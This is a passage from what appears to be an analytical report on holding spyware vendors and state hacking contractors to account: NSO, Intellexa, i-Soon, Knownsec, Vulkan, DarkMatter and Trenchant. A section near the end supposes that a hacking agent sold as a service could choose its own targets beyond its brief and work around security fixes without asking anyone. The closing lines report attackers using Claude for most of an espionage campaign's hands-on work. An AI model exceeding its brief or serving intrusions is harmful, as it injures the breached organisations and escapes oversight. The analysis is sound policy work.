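In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable without a trial. She held in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024) that NSO had broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the equivalent Californian law and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had argued that its government clients, not the company, obtained any information from the phones. Hamilton dealt with this argument in a sentence or two. The federal act also makes anyone who conspires in an offence liable, so she did not have to decide who had operated Pegasus. She said it was enough to show intent that NSO had redesigned the product to avoid detection after WhatsApp fixed the first security breach.

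The same ruling penalised NSO for withholding evidence. The court had ordered the company to hand over the code that showed how Pegasus worked. NSO produced only part of it, and only Israeli citizens in Israel could view that part. It argued that WhatsApp could hire Israeli lawyers to read the code or ask the Israeli government for an export licence to use it in the United States. Hamilton called this impracticable. Because NSO's secrecy had kept WhatsApp from proving how Pegasus chose servers, she treated the use of WhatsApp's Californian servers as a deliberate choice by NSO. That finding helped establish that a Californian court could hear the case.

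In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its costs and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. In October, in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025), Judge Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the award for costs. American constitutional law limits how far punitive damages can exceed the harm, and a higher ratio would have required "particularly egregious" conduct. Hamilton thought courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to describe NSO's conduct that way, though she added that later courts might.

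The final judgment of $4,447,190 was a fraction of what NSO spends each year on ways to install its spyware, and less than the $7.6 million that the CIA and FBI had together paid the company, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel's NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million for using WhatsApp*. The reduced sum looks more like a business expense than the deterrent to the industry that campaigners had hoped for from the $168 million verdict. The injunction that Hamilton issued in the same order was the more serious threat to NSO.

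### An injunction that WhatsApp has to police

The injunction permanently bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp and requires it to delete code taken from the service. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", and it appealed. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the order in the meantime, partly because she thought the appeal unlikely to succeed. In 2026 the appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

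The order has large gaps. It covers WhatsApp but none of Meta's other services, because the evidence concerned only WhatsApp. It also excludes NSO's government customers, who were not parties to the case. Hamilton removed a clause that would have required NSO to certify its compliance, writing that she had not required this in other cases and saw no reason to do so here.

That last omission soon mattered. According to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026), Meta asked the court in June 2026 to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had disrupted new attempts, linked to NSO, to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. Its evidence was one Meta investigator's testimony that he had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, for fear of teaching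 spyware companies how to hide. Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026) reports that Hamilton ruled in October that this was not "clear and convincing evidence" and that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by withholding the details. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

The ruling is hard to fault on its own terms, since a company accused of contempt should be able to test the evidence against it. But a year earlier Hamilton had agreed with WhatsApp that NSO's secrecy unfairly left WhatsApp to work out how Pegasus was collecting its users' messages. The injunction left WhatsApp with the same job, because it did not require NSO to document its own compliance. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures from WhatsApp would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry".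 That is too strong, because WhatsApp could still return with fuller evidence, although doing so would weaken its ability to catch the next intruder.

People whose phones were hacked by NSO's customers have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal court. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as entirely foreign, an appeals court revived it, and the district court dismissed it again in September 2026, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans another appeal. Hamilton had noted in 2024 that the key difference between WhatsApp's case and several failed ones was where the plaintiffs lived. WhatsApp, an American company with servers in California, could sue over the hacking of its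 customers, while victims abroad could not get their own cases heard.

### Intellexa and the Greek trial

Responsibility is harder to place within Intellexa, a consortium, than within NSO, which is recognisably one company. Tal Dilian, a former commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, founded Intellexa. Its spyware, Predator, came from the firm Cytrox. Sara Hamou, Dilian's business partner, specialised in setting up offshore companies and provided the consortium with management services, according to The Record. Felix Bitzios was a shareholder and former deputy administrator. The buyer in Greece was allegedly another private company, Krikel, which belonged to the businessman Yiannis Lavranos. One organisation could therefore write the software, another sell it and a third buy it, and the people who picked the targets might belong to none of them.

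In March 2022 the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that Predator had infected his phone and that the national intelligence service had also wiretapped him, as Amnesty International's *Convictions in 'Predatorgate' scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) describes. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, found that he was a target too. Local news reports put the number of people targeted in 2020 and 2021 at more than 90. The targets included ministers and military officials, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026).

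Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) says journalists reported that the intelligence service had used Predator against dozens of people alongside ordinary wiretaps. But in July 2024 Greece's Supreme Court cleared the service and political officials of wrongdoing, and only Dilian, Hamou, Bitzios and Lavranos went to trial. All four denied the charges. On February 26, 2026, after 39 hearings, an Athens court convicted them of unlawfully accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications, among other offences. The court sentenced them to more than 126 years in prison, of which they would serve eight under Greek law. They remained free pending appeal.

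These were the first convictions in the affair, and they held people who traded in the spyware criminally responsible, whereas the WhatsApp case had only made a company pay. If no official was involved, it is difficult to see why a few businessmen would want to read the phones of ministers, military officers and an opposition leader. The Athens court may have had similar doubts, since the Greek newspaper To Vima reported that it sent the trial records to prosecutors to investigate further the four defendants and others who might be implicated.

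Other evidence suggests that Intellexa could have known a good deal about its customers' work. Deibert cites an investigation that found the company had direct access to government customers' systems through TeamViewer, an ordinary program for remote technical support. This shows only that staff could get in, and technicians may have used the access just for repairs. But with that access in place, "we cannot see what our clients do" was false as a description of the system. The access was also a risk for the customers, because it let a foreign company into the machines they used for secret surveillance.

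### How the denials fit together

When someone finds spyware on their phone, nobody has to explain why that person was targeted. The vendor says that it does not operate the system and cannot see the targets. The government that probably bought the spyware says that its investigations are secret. The state that licensed the export can say that it approved a sale but never chose a victim. These answers may all be accurate.

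Vendors partly choose not to know how their customers use spyware, because a company that watched its customers would discover abuse and then have to drop them or share the blame. If NSO really does not know whom its customers target, it cannot check whether they keep to their contracts.

The three parties also help to protect one another's secrets. NSO cited Israeli export rules to explain why it could not give an American court its code. Whether or not Israel intended this, rules meant to control where spyware goes also made it harder to find out how the spyware worked. Deibert writes that suspicions of close links between NSO and the Israeli government are well grounded. If they are right, the licensing authority has its own interests in what NSO sells and to whom.

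### The case for lawful use

Spyware solves a real problem for police. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the devices at either end can read them, so serving a warrant on the company will not produce their text. Investigators who need the messages have to get them from a phone. Breaking into one suspect's phone arguably does less harm than weakening encryption for WhatsApp's three billion users, which is the alternative police forces tend to ask for.

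NSO makes a version of this argument. The Record's *Jury orders NSO to pay Meta $168 million over WhatsApp hack* reports that after the 2025 verdict, the company said its technology had supported operations that saved many lives, including American ones, and complained that the jury never heard about them. American agencies evidently saw some value in Pegasus too. The New York Times reported that the FBI bought it for testing and that the CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase.

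The WhatsApp case produced very little evidence of how often Pegasus catches criminals. NSO's expert, Joshua Minkler, drew on his experience of state and federal cases in Indiana to testify about how encryption hinders investigators. But he had never seen Pegasus in use and knew of its successes only from public sources such as newspapers. Hamilton refused to consider press reports of successful investigations and, in fairness, also ignored press reports of abuse.

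Some of NSO's customers probably used Pegasus as advertised. A vendor could show how many did by letting an independent auditor examine a sample of cases, without publishing any target's name. NSO prefers to say that it cannot see the targets at all, but that would mean it cannot vouch for the legitimate cases either.

### What the rules achieved

Israel's export licences are the only one of these controls that applies before a sale, so they are in principle the strongest. A licence can keep spyware from a government with a bad record, but it does much less to stop an approved government from later using the spyware against journalists, unless someone checks what happens after delivery. There is little public evidence of such checks. NSO's known customers included Saudi Arabia, and Deibert writes that vendors kept supporting Saudi Arabia and Mexico despite repeated abuses.

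The American measures work mainly by making it harder for vendors to do business. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that the listing creates a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials will normally refuse a licence to export controlled American goods or technology to either company. The listing does not forbid other governments from buying NSO's Pegasus spyware. In 2024 NSO's chief executive testified that the company still had working ways of installing it.

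Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in 2023, bars federal agencies from buying spyware that poses a risk to national security or that comes from firms whose products have played a part in human rights abuses. One reason for the order was that someone had used Pegasus against the phones of numerous American officials posted abroad. The order applies only to the US government, but that is a very large customer, and a contract with it would reassure other buyers. Probably the best evidence that the American restrictions hurt NSO is that the company has lobbied Congress for years to escape them.

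The Biden administration also imposed sanctions on spyware firms and people connected with them, and began to organise more than two dozen countries behind similar measures. Washington has since lifted some of the sanctions. The Pall Mall Process, an international effort to deal with commercial hacking tools, added a code of practice in 2025. Responsible governments can use such codes to decide what to ask of a vendor, but the codes give no one the power to order the production of documents, and NSO resisted even a federal court that had that power.

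All of the American measures depend on who is in office. NSO now belongs to a group of American investors led by David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel who was once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer. Deibert thinks the sale makes relief from the restrictions more likely, especially if the US government starts to hire private firms for offensive operations. NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026. American ownership could also bring the company more firmly within reach of American courts.

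Vendors have changed in some ways under this pressure. NSO cut off abusive customers, though it is unclear whether any government rule prompted it to. It says it no longer installs Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers. Executives now risk prison as well as fines, at least in Greece. But NSO continued to collect WhatsApp messages from infected phones, which its lawyers did not dispute. It had also looked for a new route whenever WhatsApp closed one. The rules made selling spyware to governments riskier and more expensive, but did not much change what governments could do with it.

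### What carries over to an AI agent

If a company sold governments an AI agent for hacking and ran it on its own servers, much of the argument over Pegasus would come back. The customer would type in a goal, the system would do the rest, and the vendor would say that the customer had operated it. The vendor would hold records of several governments' secret operations in one place, as Hacking Team did. Its staff could probably view those operations, as Intellexa's could, unless it designed the service to prevent this.

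Other things would be different:

| | Spyware such as Pegasus | An AI agent sold as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | An official enters a phone number | An official may set only a goal, and the agent may choose which systems to enter |
| Getting past a security fix | The vendor's engineers decide to try again | The agent may find another way without asking anyone |
| Likely harm from a mistake | Spying on the wrong person | Spying on the wrong organisation, or damaging systems if the agent can alter them |

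The phone number entered into Pegasus fully defines the scope of the surveillance, so a judge can write it on a warrant and an auditor can check it afterwards. Officials who abuse Pegasus still have to select each target individually, so in principle every abuse traces back to a person who chose the victim. A goal given to an autonomous agent, such as "find out what this ministry plans to do", defines the scope much more loosely. The agent might reasonably enter a supplier's network to achieve it, even though nobody had named the supplier as a target.

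Security fixes matter legally because Hamilton inferred NSO's intent from its redesign of Pegasus after WhatsApp stopped it. If an agent worked around a fix by itself, there might be no engineer's decision from which to infer intent. A court could still find intent in the sale of a system built to keep trying, and probably should, but the WhatsApp ruling does not settle that. Conspiracy made it unnecessary to decide whether NSO or its customer had done the hacking, but it depends on people agreeing to do something unlawful. It therefore fits a customer who asks for a particular phone to be hacked better than one whose agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to.

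The developer of the AI model that the agent runs on could be in WhatsApp's position. It might detect that a vendor was breaking its terms and cut off the account, but to prove this in court it might have to explain how it knew. If the agent sent its requests through the developer's servers, the developer could see the instructions as well as the traces left behind, an advantage over WhatsApp. It would lose that advantage if the vendor downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines.

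## What leaks and court cases revealed about hacking contractors (2014–2026)

Contractors that break into computers themselves and deliver the contents cannot argue, as NSO can, that their customers did the spying. They usually avoid publicity, so outsiders know about them mostly from leaked files and criminal cases. Leaked chats show what staff wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to read it, but employees exaggerate, and leakers may release files selectively. An indictment gives only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is better evidence, but it covers only what the defendant agreed to admit.

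### i-Soon's customers and prices

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai security company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included staff chats, sales slides and lists of the data the company had accessed in each break-in. Security experts who reviewed the documents told Krebs on Security (2024) they believed the material was genuine. In March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* reported that all ten were at large, so no court has tested the allegations.

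According to the federal indictment in the Southern District of New York, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's police ministry and its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, across at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. i-Soon allegedly charged them the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyse the contents.

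The leaked contracts support the claim that customers were paying for stolen email. In *Same Same, but Different*, an analysis for the security firm Margin Research, Bernsen (2024) found that an army branch in Hubei and the police in the city of Haikou had specifically asked i-Soon for regular deliveries of the contents of victims' mailboxes, so the officials did not need to know how to hack.

i-Soon also sold hacking software and trained police to hack for themselves. Bernsen points out that a small Western firm would rarely offer so many services at once, and suggests that i-Soon did so to even out an unstable income. For anyone trying to supervise the company, this mixture would have been awkward. In 2018, for example, police allegedly used i-Soon's software to enter the email account of an employee at a New York newspaper. The same year the company's staff and the Shanghai police allegedly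 used the same software together against the office of a religious leader. A rule that covered only tools, or only operations, would have missed part of the business.

i-Soon had around 100 employees, and in 2022 one of its engineers wrote that only four or five people in the department could break into anything. The chief executive, Wu Haibo, boasted in a private chat that the company's 2021 revenue was 70 million yuan, or about $9.7 million. Prosecutors put that year's revenue at tens of millions of dollars and said executives expected about $75 million by 2025. A boast would be more likely to overstate revenue, so it is unclear why Wu's figure is the lower one.

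In some of the alleged work, i-Soon followed police orders closely. In December 2016 Wang Liyu, a police officer in Chengdu, had i-Soon knock offline the website of a New York newspaper that opposed the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2017 another officer, Sheng Jing, wanted to know which internet addresses inside China had visited the site. i-Soon had that information from an earlier break-in at the newspaper and sold the police a spreadsheet, which was meant to help them find dissidents.

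### Hacking first and finding a buyer later

Prosecutors allege that i-Soon also broke into some systems on its own initiative and then offered the data to different bureaus. The New York State Assembly seems to have been one such victim. In July 2022 i-Soon employees entered at least one email account there, copied its contents and tried to sell the emails to several branches of the Ministry of State Security. To attract interest, they showed officers a message to the Assembly from members of a religious group that China bans.

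Between 2022 and 2023, i-Soon employees allegedly gained access to about 200 email addresses at a more valuable target, an American religious organisation with millions of members. At the usual prices, that many inboxes would have cost between $2 million and $15 million. Probably no bureau bought them all, but selling even a fraction would have mattered to a company that had recently taken in $9.7 million, according to its chief executive. The sellers approached both ministries, and at least one customer responded with "further interest and direction". After that, i-Soon was no longer hacking the organisation purely on its own initiative, which could matter under the legal test of whether a state instructed or directed an outsider.

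Under this arrangement, a bureau pays only for results and can truthfully deny having ordered the break-in. But it also lets a contractor's sales department choose whom China hacks. Breaking into an American legislature carries a diplomatic risk, and i-Soon's staff had little reason to weigh that risk against a sale. With 43 possible customers, the company could also try another bureau if one refused. Dozens of bureaus shared this one contractor, and there is no sign that any of them saw all of its work.

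Even when a customer provided a list of targets, i-Soon did not always follow it. In one chat reported by Krebs on Security, an employee told his boss that they had just hacked a university on their latest list, and the boss replied that the university was not on it. This looks like carelessness, but the effect on the university was the same as if it had been deliberate. The customer might never have learned of the mistake if the boss had not checked.

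i-Soon also resold other people's break-ins. In 2018 its chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, allegedly sold the Ministry of State Security access to several inboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry, which "a close associate" of the company had obtained. The buyer was therefore at least two steps away from whoever did the hacking. In late 2022 Chen, by then a former employee, tried to sell access to inboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry. The associate had supplied samples but had lost access and never regained it. It is hard to imagine a clearer example of why secret goods are difficult to buy, since the ministry could read the samples but could not easily check that the rest existed.

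Liang Guodong, like Chen, allegedly continued hacking after leaving i-Soon, trying in May 2018 to get into about 63 email accounts at the US Department of Commerce and its trade agency. He failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity at login. The indictment names no official who asked him to do this. He may have had a customer or hoped to find one. Either way, whatever control the bureaus had over i-Soon did not obviously extend to him.

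### Rivals, friends and unhappy staff

Screening and competition are standard remedies for unreliable contractors, and on paper i-Soon's customers had both. Mei Danowski, a former intelligence analyst who studies Chinese security firms, told Krebs on Security that i-Soon held the highest secrecy classification available to a non-state firm. i-Soon also had many competitors.

The competitors were often also partners. NoSugarTech, a start-up in Chengdu, recruited from the same pool of hackers as i-Soon, worked with it on contracts and sold it the use of a software flaw. Bernsen describes Qi Anxin, a much larger listed company, as i-Soon's main contractor, its competitor and a possible investor. Both founders of i-Soon implied that they drank with staff of Chengdu 404, a company whose employees the United States had charged with hacking in 2020. Chengdu 404 later sued i-Soon over a software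 contract. Danowski took the lawsuit as a sign that one company had been the other's subcontractor.

These relationships affected prices as well as secrecy. *Inside Chinese hacking company's culture of influence, alcohol and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024), an Associated Press report on the leaked chats, describes executives entertaining officials at lavish dinners, paying thousands of dollars in "introduction fees" and colluding with competitors to rig bids. A bureau that thought it was receiving competing bids may have been choosing among companies that had already agreed on the winner.

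Software flaws also passed through this network. The i-Soon founders' chats suggest that the police ministry collected flaws demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and distributed them to provincial police. If a flaw was not yet ready for use, private firms could be assigned to turn it into a working exploit. Bernsen treats the chats as confirmation of this system. The founders were well connected, but they were describing what they had heard from contacts and do not seem to have received the Tianfu Cup flaws themselves.

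i-Soon's employees complained about long hours and low pay, and some discussed with their bosses how much they had just lost gambling online at work. Competitors poached staff and tools from one another. Danowski thinks a disgruntled employee probably leaked the files. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, reached the same conclusion, noting that somebody had registered the email account behind the GitHub profile a month before the leak. If they are right, China's ministries lost control of secrets about their own operations because a supplier treated its staff badly, which is not something that a secrecy classification is likely to measure.

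Dave Aitel, a former scientist at the US National Security Agency who has also worked with Margin Research, was amused that Chinese firms had the usual problems of government contractors. "This leak just shows there's layers of contractors all the way down," he said. American agencies also hire contractors for cyber operations, but there is no comparable public evidence of American firms hacking foreign legislatures in the hope of selling the emails to the CIA.

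The threat of American charges does not seem to have changed much at i-Soon. Prosecutors say employees understood that their work could lead to sanctions and indictments. Bernsen found that public accusations can serve as advertising for a hacking group, though they also led some employees to look for other jobs, usually at similar firms. Britain sanctioned i-Soon in December 2025. China's government called the sanctions "political manipulation", according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025).

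### The Microsoft Exchange campaign

i-Soon's known break-ins were mostly of particular organisations. The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, affected thousands of computers around the world. Microsoft publicly attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers that March and named the group Hafnium. Whittaker (2025), in *US government confirms arrest of Chinese national accused of stealing COVID research*, gave a figure of more than 60,000 servers.

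American prosecutors later charged two men, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, over intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021. Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker* alleges that officers at the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau directed both the theft of COVID-19 research and the use of flaws in Exchange.

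The early targets made sense for an intelligence service. In 2020 the hackers allegedly went after American universities and scientists working on vaccines, treatments and tests. Late that year they began using the Exchange flaws against a law firm and other organisations that knew about American policy and policymakers. A few months later the wider campaign had reached thousands of machines, most of which probably held no mail that anyone in Shanghai wanted to read.

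The public evidence supports the conclusion that paying a contractor and giving it official direction did not keep the Hafnium campaign to a small set of useful targets. It does not prove that the contractors disobeyed. Officers may have decided to have them break into every server they could reach and sort out the useful ones afterwards, or may have asked for results without limiting how to get them. The hackers may also have widened the campaign themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice describes some of Xu's alleged intrusions as part of the campaign, which is not the same as accusing him of carrying out all of it.

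The campaign probably hurt the state too, because its thousands of victims gave Microsoft, allied governments and the FBI strong reason to investigate. A breach of only a few law firms might have stayed secret for years. The US government and its allies condemned the campaign as "indiscriminate", a word the Justice Department repeated in the subheading of its announcement four years later.

A grand jury charged Xu and Zhang in November 2023, but prosecutors kept the indictment sealed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Italian authorities detained Xu in Milan on July 3, 2025, as he left a plane from China. Zhang was still at large when prosecutors announced the arrest. Italy extradited Xu on April 25, 2026, and he appeared in federal court in Houston. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called it rare for a Chinese hacker to appear in an American court. By keeping the charges secret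 until Xu travelled, prosecutors avoided a problem they had in the Iranian and Russian cases, where most defendants stayed in their own countries.

A trial could help to establish who widened the campaign, if the evidence includes the officers' instructions. For now, more is known about the companies. SentinelLABS's *China's Covert Capabilities* identified more than ten patents for intrusive data-collection technology belonging to firms named in American indictments as working for Hafnium. The patents covered ways of getting data from encrypted devices and phones, among other things, and SentinelLABS had often seen no reports of the group using such capabilities. They suggest that these contractors could offer more than the known Hafnium attacks reveal, including to other customers, although a patent does not show that anyone used the technology.

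Another Chinese contractor, Integrity Technology Group, shows how one company can be involved in the work of several hacking groups. In October 2026 agencies from seven countries warned in the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) that the company, which Britain had sanctioned together with i-Soon, had enabled Chinese government-linked hackers to steal data from organisations worldwide. The hackers combined automated scanning with manual work. American authorities also seized two tools, MicroScan and FishHub, which Flax Typhoon and other Chinese state-linked hackers had used against critical infrastructure (Arghire, *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools*, 2026). Shared tools and suppliers weaken the assumption that each set of techniques belongs to one group. After the i-Soon leak, Danowski had also said that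 telling groups apart was getting harder.

### The Knownsec files

In late 2025, another Chinese security company, Knownsec, appeared to suffer a leak like i-Soon's. Cimpanu (2025), in *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, reported that an unknown person had put more than 12,000 internal documents on GitHub and that the files disappeared before many people could copy them.

The evidence on Knownsec is much weaker than for i-Soon. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) rests on images of 65 documents, which one of the few people with access had uploaded elsewhere. Resecurity, another security company, said it had acquired the complete set. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* also describes a set of more than 12,000 files, and concludes that Knownsec secretly worked for Chinese agencies including the police ministry. All three companies sell information about hackers, so they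 benefit from interest in a dramatic leak. Outsiders cannot easily check their accounts against the original files.

Knownsec allegedly held foreign data, including 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of call records from the South Korean telephone company LG U-Plus. Holding the data would not prove that Knownsec stole it, because the company could have copied some of it from servers that their owners had left open, or bought files that others had stolen. Risky Bulletin, the newsletter that published Cimpanu's report, said the leak looked "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's.

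China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of any breach at Knownsec. If the leaked files are genuine, they are good evidence that the company had close government ties and failed to protect its own records, but not yet that it hacked without orders or exceeded a customer's limits. It would be unfair to assume it did because another Chinese contractor did.

### NTC Vulkan's unfinished picture

Documents from NTC Vulkan, a Russian software company, became public in 2023. They contain a good deal about what the company was building but very little about whether anybody used it. In *Analyzing the Russian Vulkan Files Leak for Impacts to ICS/OT Operations*, Dragos expressed moderate confidence that the documents were legitimate and that someone had leaked or stolen them from a Russian contracting repository. LevelBlue's *Analyzing the NTC Vulkan Leak* could not confirm their authenticity but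 found their details consistent throughout. LevelBlue also thought it highly probable that Vulkan was cooperating with Russia's Defence Ministry, and in particular with Sandworm, a hacking group within military intelligence.

The files describe three projects, which SecurityWeek dated to between 2016 and 2020:

| Project | Dates of the documents | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 2018–2019 | Collecting data on a large scale |
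| Amesit | 2016–2018 | Influencing public opinion, and operations connected with industrial control systems |
| Krystal-2B | 2018–2020 | Simulating coordinated attacks on information and industrial systems, using Amesit |

Mandiant, an American security company that studied the files, found no evidence of how or when the tools could be used. LevelBlue described what the software could do "if fully developed". Even the most alarming project, Krystal-2B, was a training system that simulated attacks on industrial systems. This is a reason for concern, but simulations do no physical damage, and defenders might also want to practise against such attacks.

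This makes Vulkan a poor example of a contractor out of control. Nothing in these accounts suggests that its engineers chose victims or exceeded their orders. Its customers could also inspect the software before accepting it, while i-Soon's customers could not do the same with a mailbox that was only partly delivered.

Vulkan failed to keep its project documents secret, and foreign governments learned from them what sort of operations Russia wanted to prepare for, possibly before it had carried out any. The leak also suggests that a state needs to protect its deniability before an attack begins. Even if the state hides its part in the operation well, a contractor's old specification may show that it ordered a tool for the purpose.

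### DarkMatter's American staff

A government can protect its files more easily than it can stop former contractors from using their skills elsewhere. Deibert describes how DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates, employed former contractors of the US National Security Agency and the CIA. In hacking operations known as Project Raven, people with this background worked for a foreign government. Some of the operations affected Americans, reportedly including government officials.

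In 2021 three people involved entered into deferred prosecution agreements with the US Department of Justice on charges of conspiring to break American export controls and computer fraud law. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charges and eventually drop them if the defendant keeps to its terms. The three admitted providing unlicensed "defense services" to a foreign government, in a scheme that involved targeting American citizens, journalists and political dissidents.

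American law can treat military assistance to a foreign government as an export, even when that assistance is mainly expertise. This gives prosecutors a way to pursue former staff without proving that they stole documents or code. But prosecutors first have to find out what those people do abroad, and in this case the authorities acted after operations had already affected Americans.

The American contracting rules that Maurer admired help officials supervise people only while they work on American projects. Once someone leaves for a foreign company, their clearance has mostly made them more attractive to hire. A patriotic employee could take a job in the Emirates, an American partner, believing that the work was counterterrorism approved by both governments, then find that the targets included Americans. The published admissions do not establish what each employee believed at the start,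 but they show that training and loyalty at one employer did not determine whom people later used their skills for.

### The executive who sold his employer's exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that developed exploits. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had taken at least eight exploit components over three years, starting in 2022, and sold them to a Russian broker. The components were meant only for the US government and selected allies. The broker publicly advertised that it resold exploits to customers including the Russian government.

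His background should have reassured an employer. Lawfare reported that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the companies that became Trenchant, and by the time of his arrest he was its general manager. The person stealing the software therefore held the job that ordinary employees might have feared would let someone notice it was missing.

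Lawfare reported that Williams earned $1.3 million from the sales, the same sum that the court later ordered him to forfeit, but Militarnyi's *Ex-L3Harris Technologies Executive Convicted in USA Over Sale of Sensitive Cyber Components* put his cryptocurrency payments at up to $4 million. The lower figure has better support. It averages about $160,000 per component, though prices may have varied widely, and a component is not necessarily a complete exploit.

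L3Harris lost much more than Williams gained. He admitted causing an estimated $35 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). A thief can sell stolen code cheaply because he did not pay for the research. The estimate covers the company's losses and may leave out the most serious harm. A rival could use the secret capability that the government had paid for, or learn how to defend against it.

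In February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop reported that the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the broker. This response was much more forceful than most of the proxies described above have faced, and it was possible largely because Williams worked for an American company and came before an American court.

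The sentence and the sanctions could not undo the sale of the exploits. The Russian government is a likely recipient, given the customers the broker advertised, but the advertising does not prove that it received them. The Justice Department also did not specify which exploits Williams had sold, so outsiders can't easily connect them to later attacks. Software makers can fix the underlying flaws if someone tells them what they are. Those fixes would protect potential victims in every country, including people the US government and its allies hoped to spy on, so officials may have had mixed feelings about disclosing the flaws.

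### Failures by firm

These firms went wrong in different ways, and the evidence for some of the entries below is much stronger than for others. At Trenchant, one executive stole tools, and no evidence here suggests that the company ordered or approved the theft.

| Firm | Failure | How it came to light | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Speculative hacking, a mistaken target, former staff who kept hacking or selling, poor security | A leak, probably by an employee, then a US indictment | Experts consider the files genuine; no court has tested the charges |
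| Shanghai Powerock | Alleged part in a campaign that widened to thousands of servers | Microsoft exposed the campaign; US prosecutors later named the firm | Allegations; it is unclear who widened the campaign |
| Knownsec | Poor security | An unknown person posted internal files | Few outsiders have seen the full set |
| NTC Vulkan | Poor security | Someone leaked or stole project documents | Probably genuine; no evidence of use |
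| DarkMatter | Drift of staff from American work to a foreign government, and operations that reached Americans | Press reports and a US prosecution | Admissions by three people |
| Trenchant | Theft of tools by its general manager | A US prosecution | A guilty plea |

This table can't show how often contractors fail, because it includes only those that were exposed. i-Soon's modest skills and miserable employees probably made it more likely to leak than a better-run competitor. A contractor that paid well, protected its files and stayed out of American networks could be doing much worse things without appearing in the table.

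i-Soon itself shows how much the method of discovery matters. Earlier reporting on the leak mainly described targets such as the governments of India, Taiwan and Mongolia and contained little about the United States, as Fortune (2025) noted. The American indictment then added US agencies, a university, news organisations and Chinese dissidents living in America. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader who had seen only one would have had a rather different idea of the company.

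There is no public evidence in any of these cases that the government paying for the work discovered the problem through routine supervision. Such discoveries may happen fairly often and stay secret, since an agency can quietly cancel a contract. But the known failures became public through unhappy employees, unknown leakers, victims, reporters, and foreign or domestic prosecutors, and a government cannot count on any of them to warn it during an operation.

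## AI agents enter state cyber operations (2025–2026)

A shortage of skilled hackers limited how much a contractor like i-Soon could do. In September 2025, investigators began finding operations in which AI agents did most of the skilled work while a few people, sometimes only one, supervised them.

### The campaign Anthropic discovered

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, noticed suspicious activity. Hackers were using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

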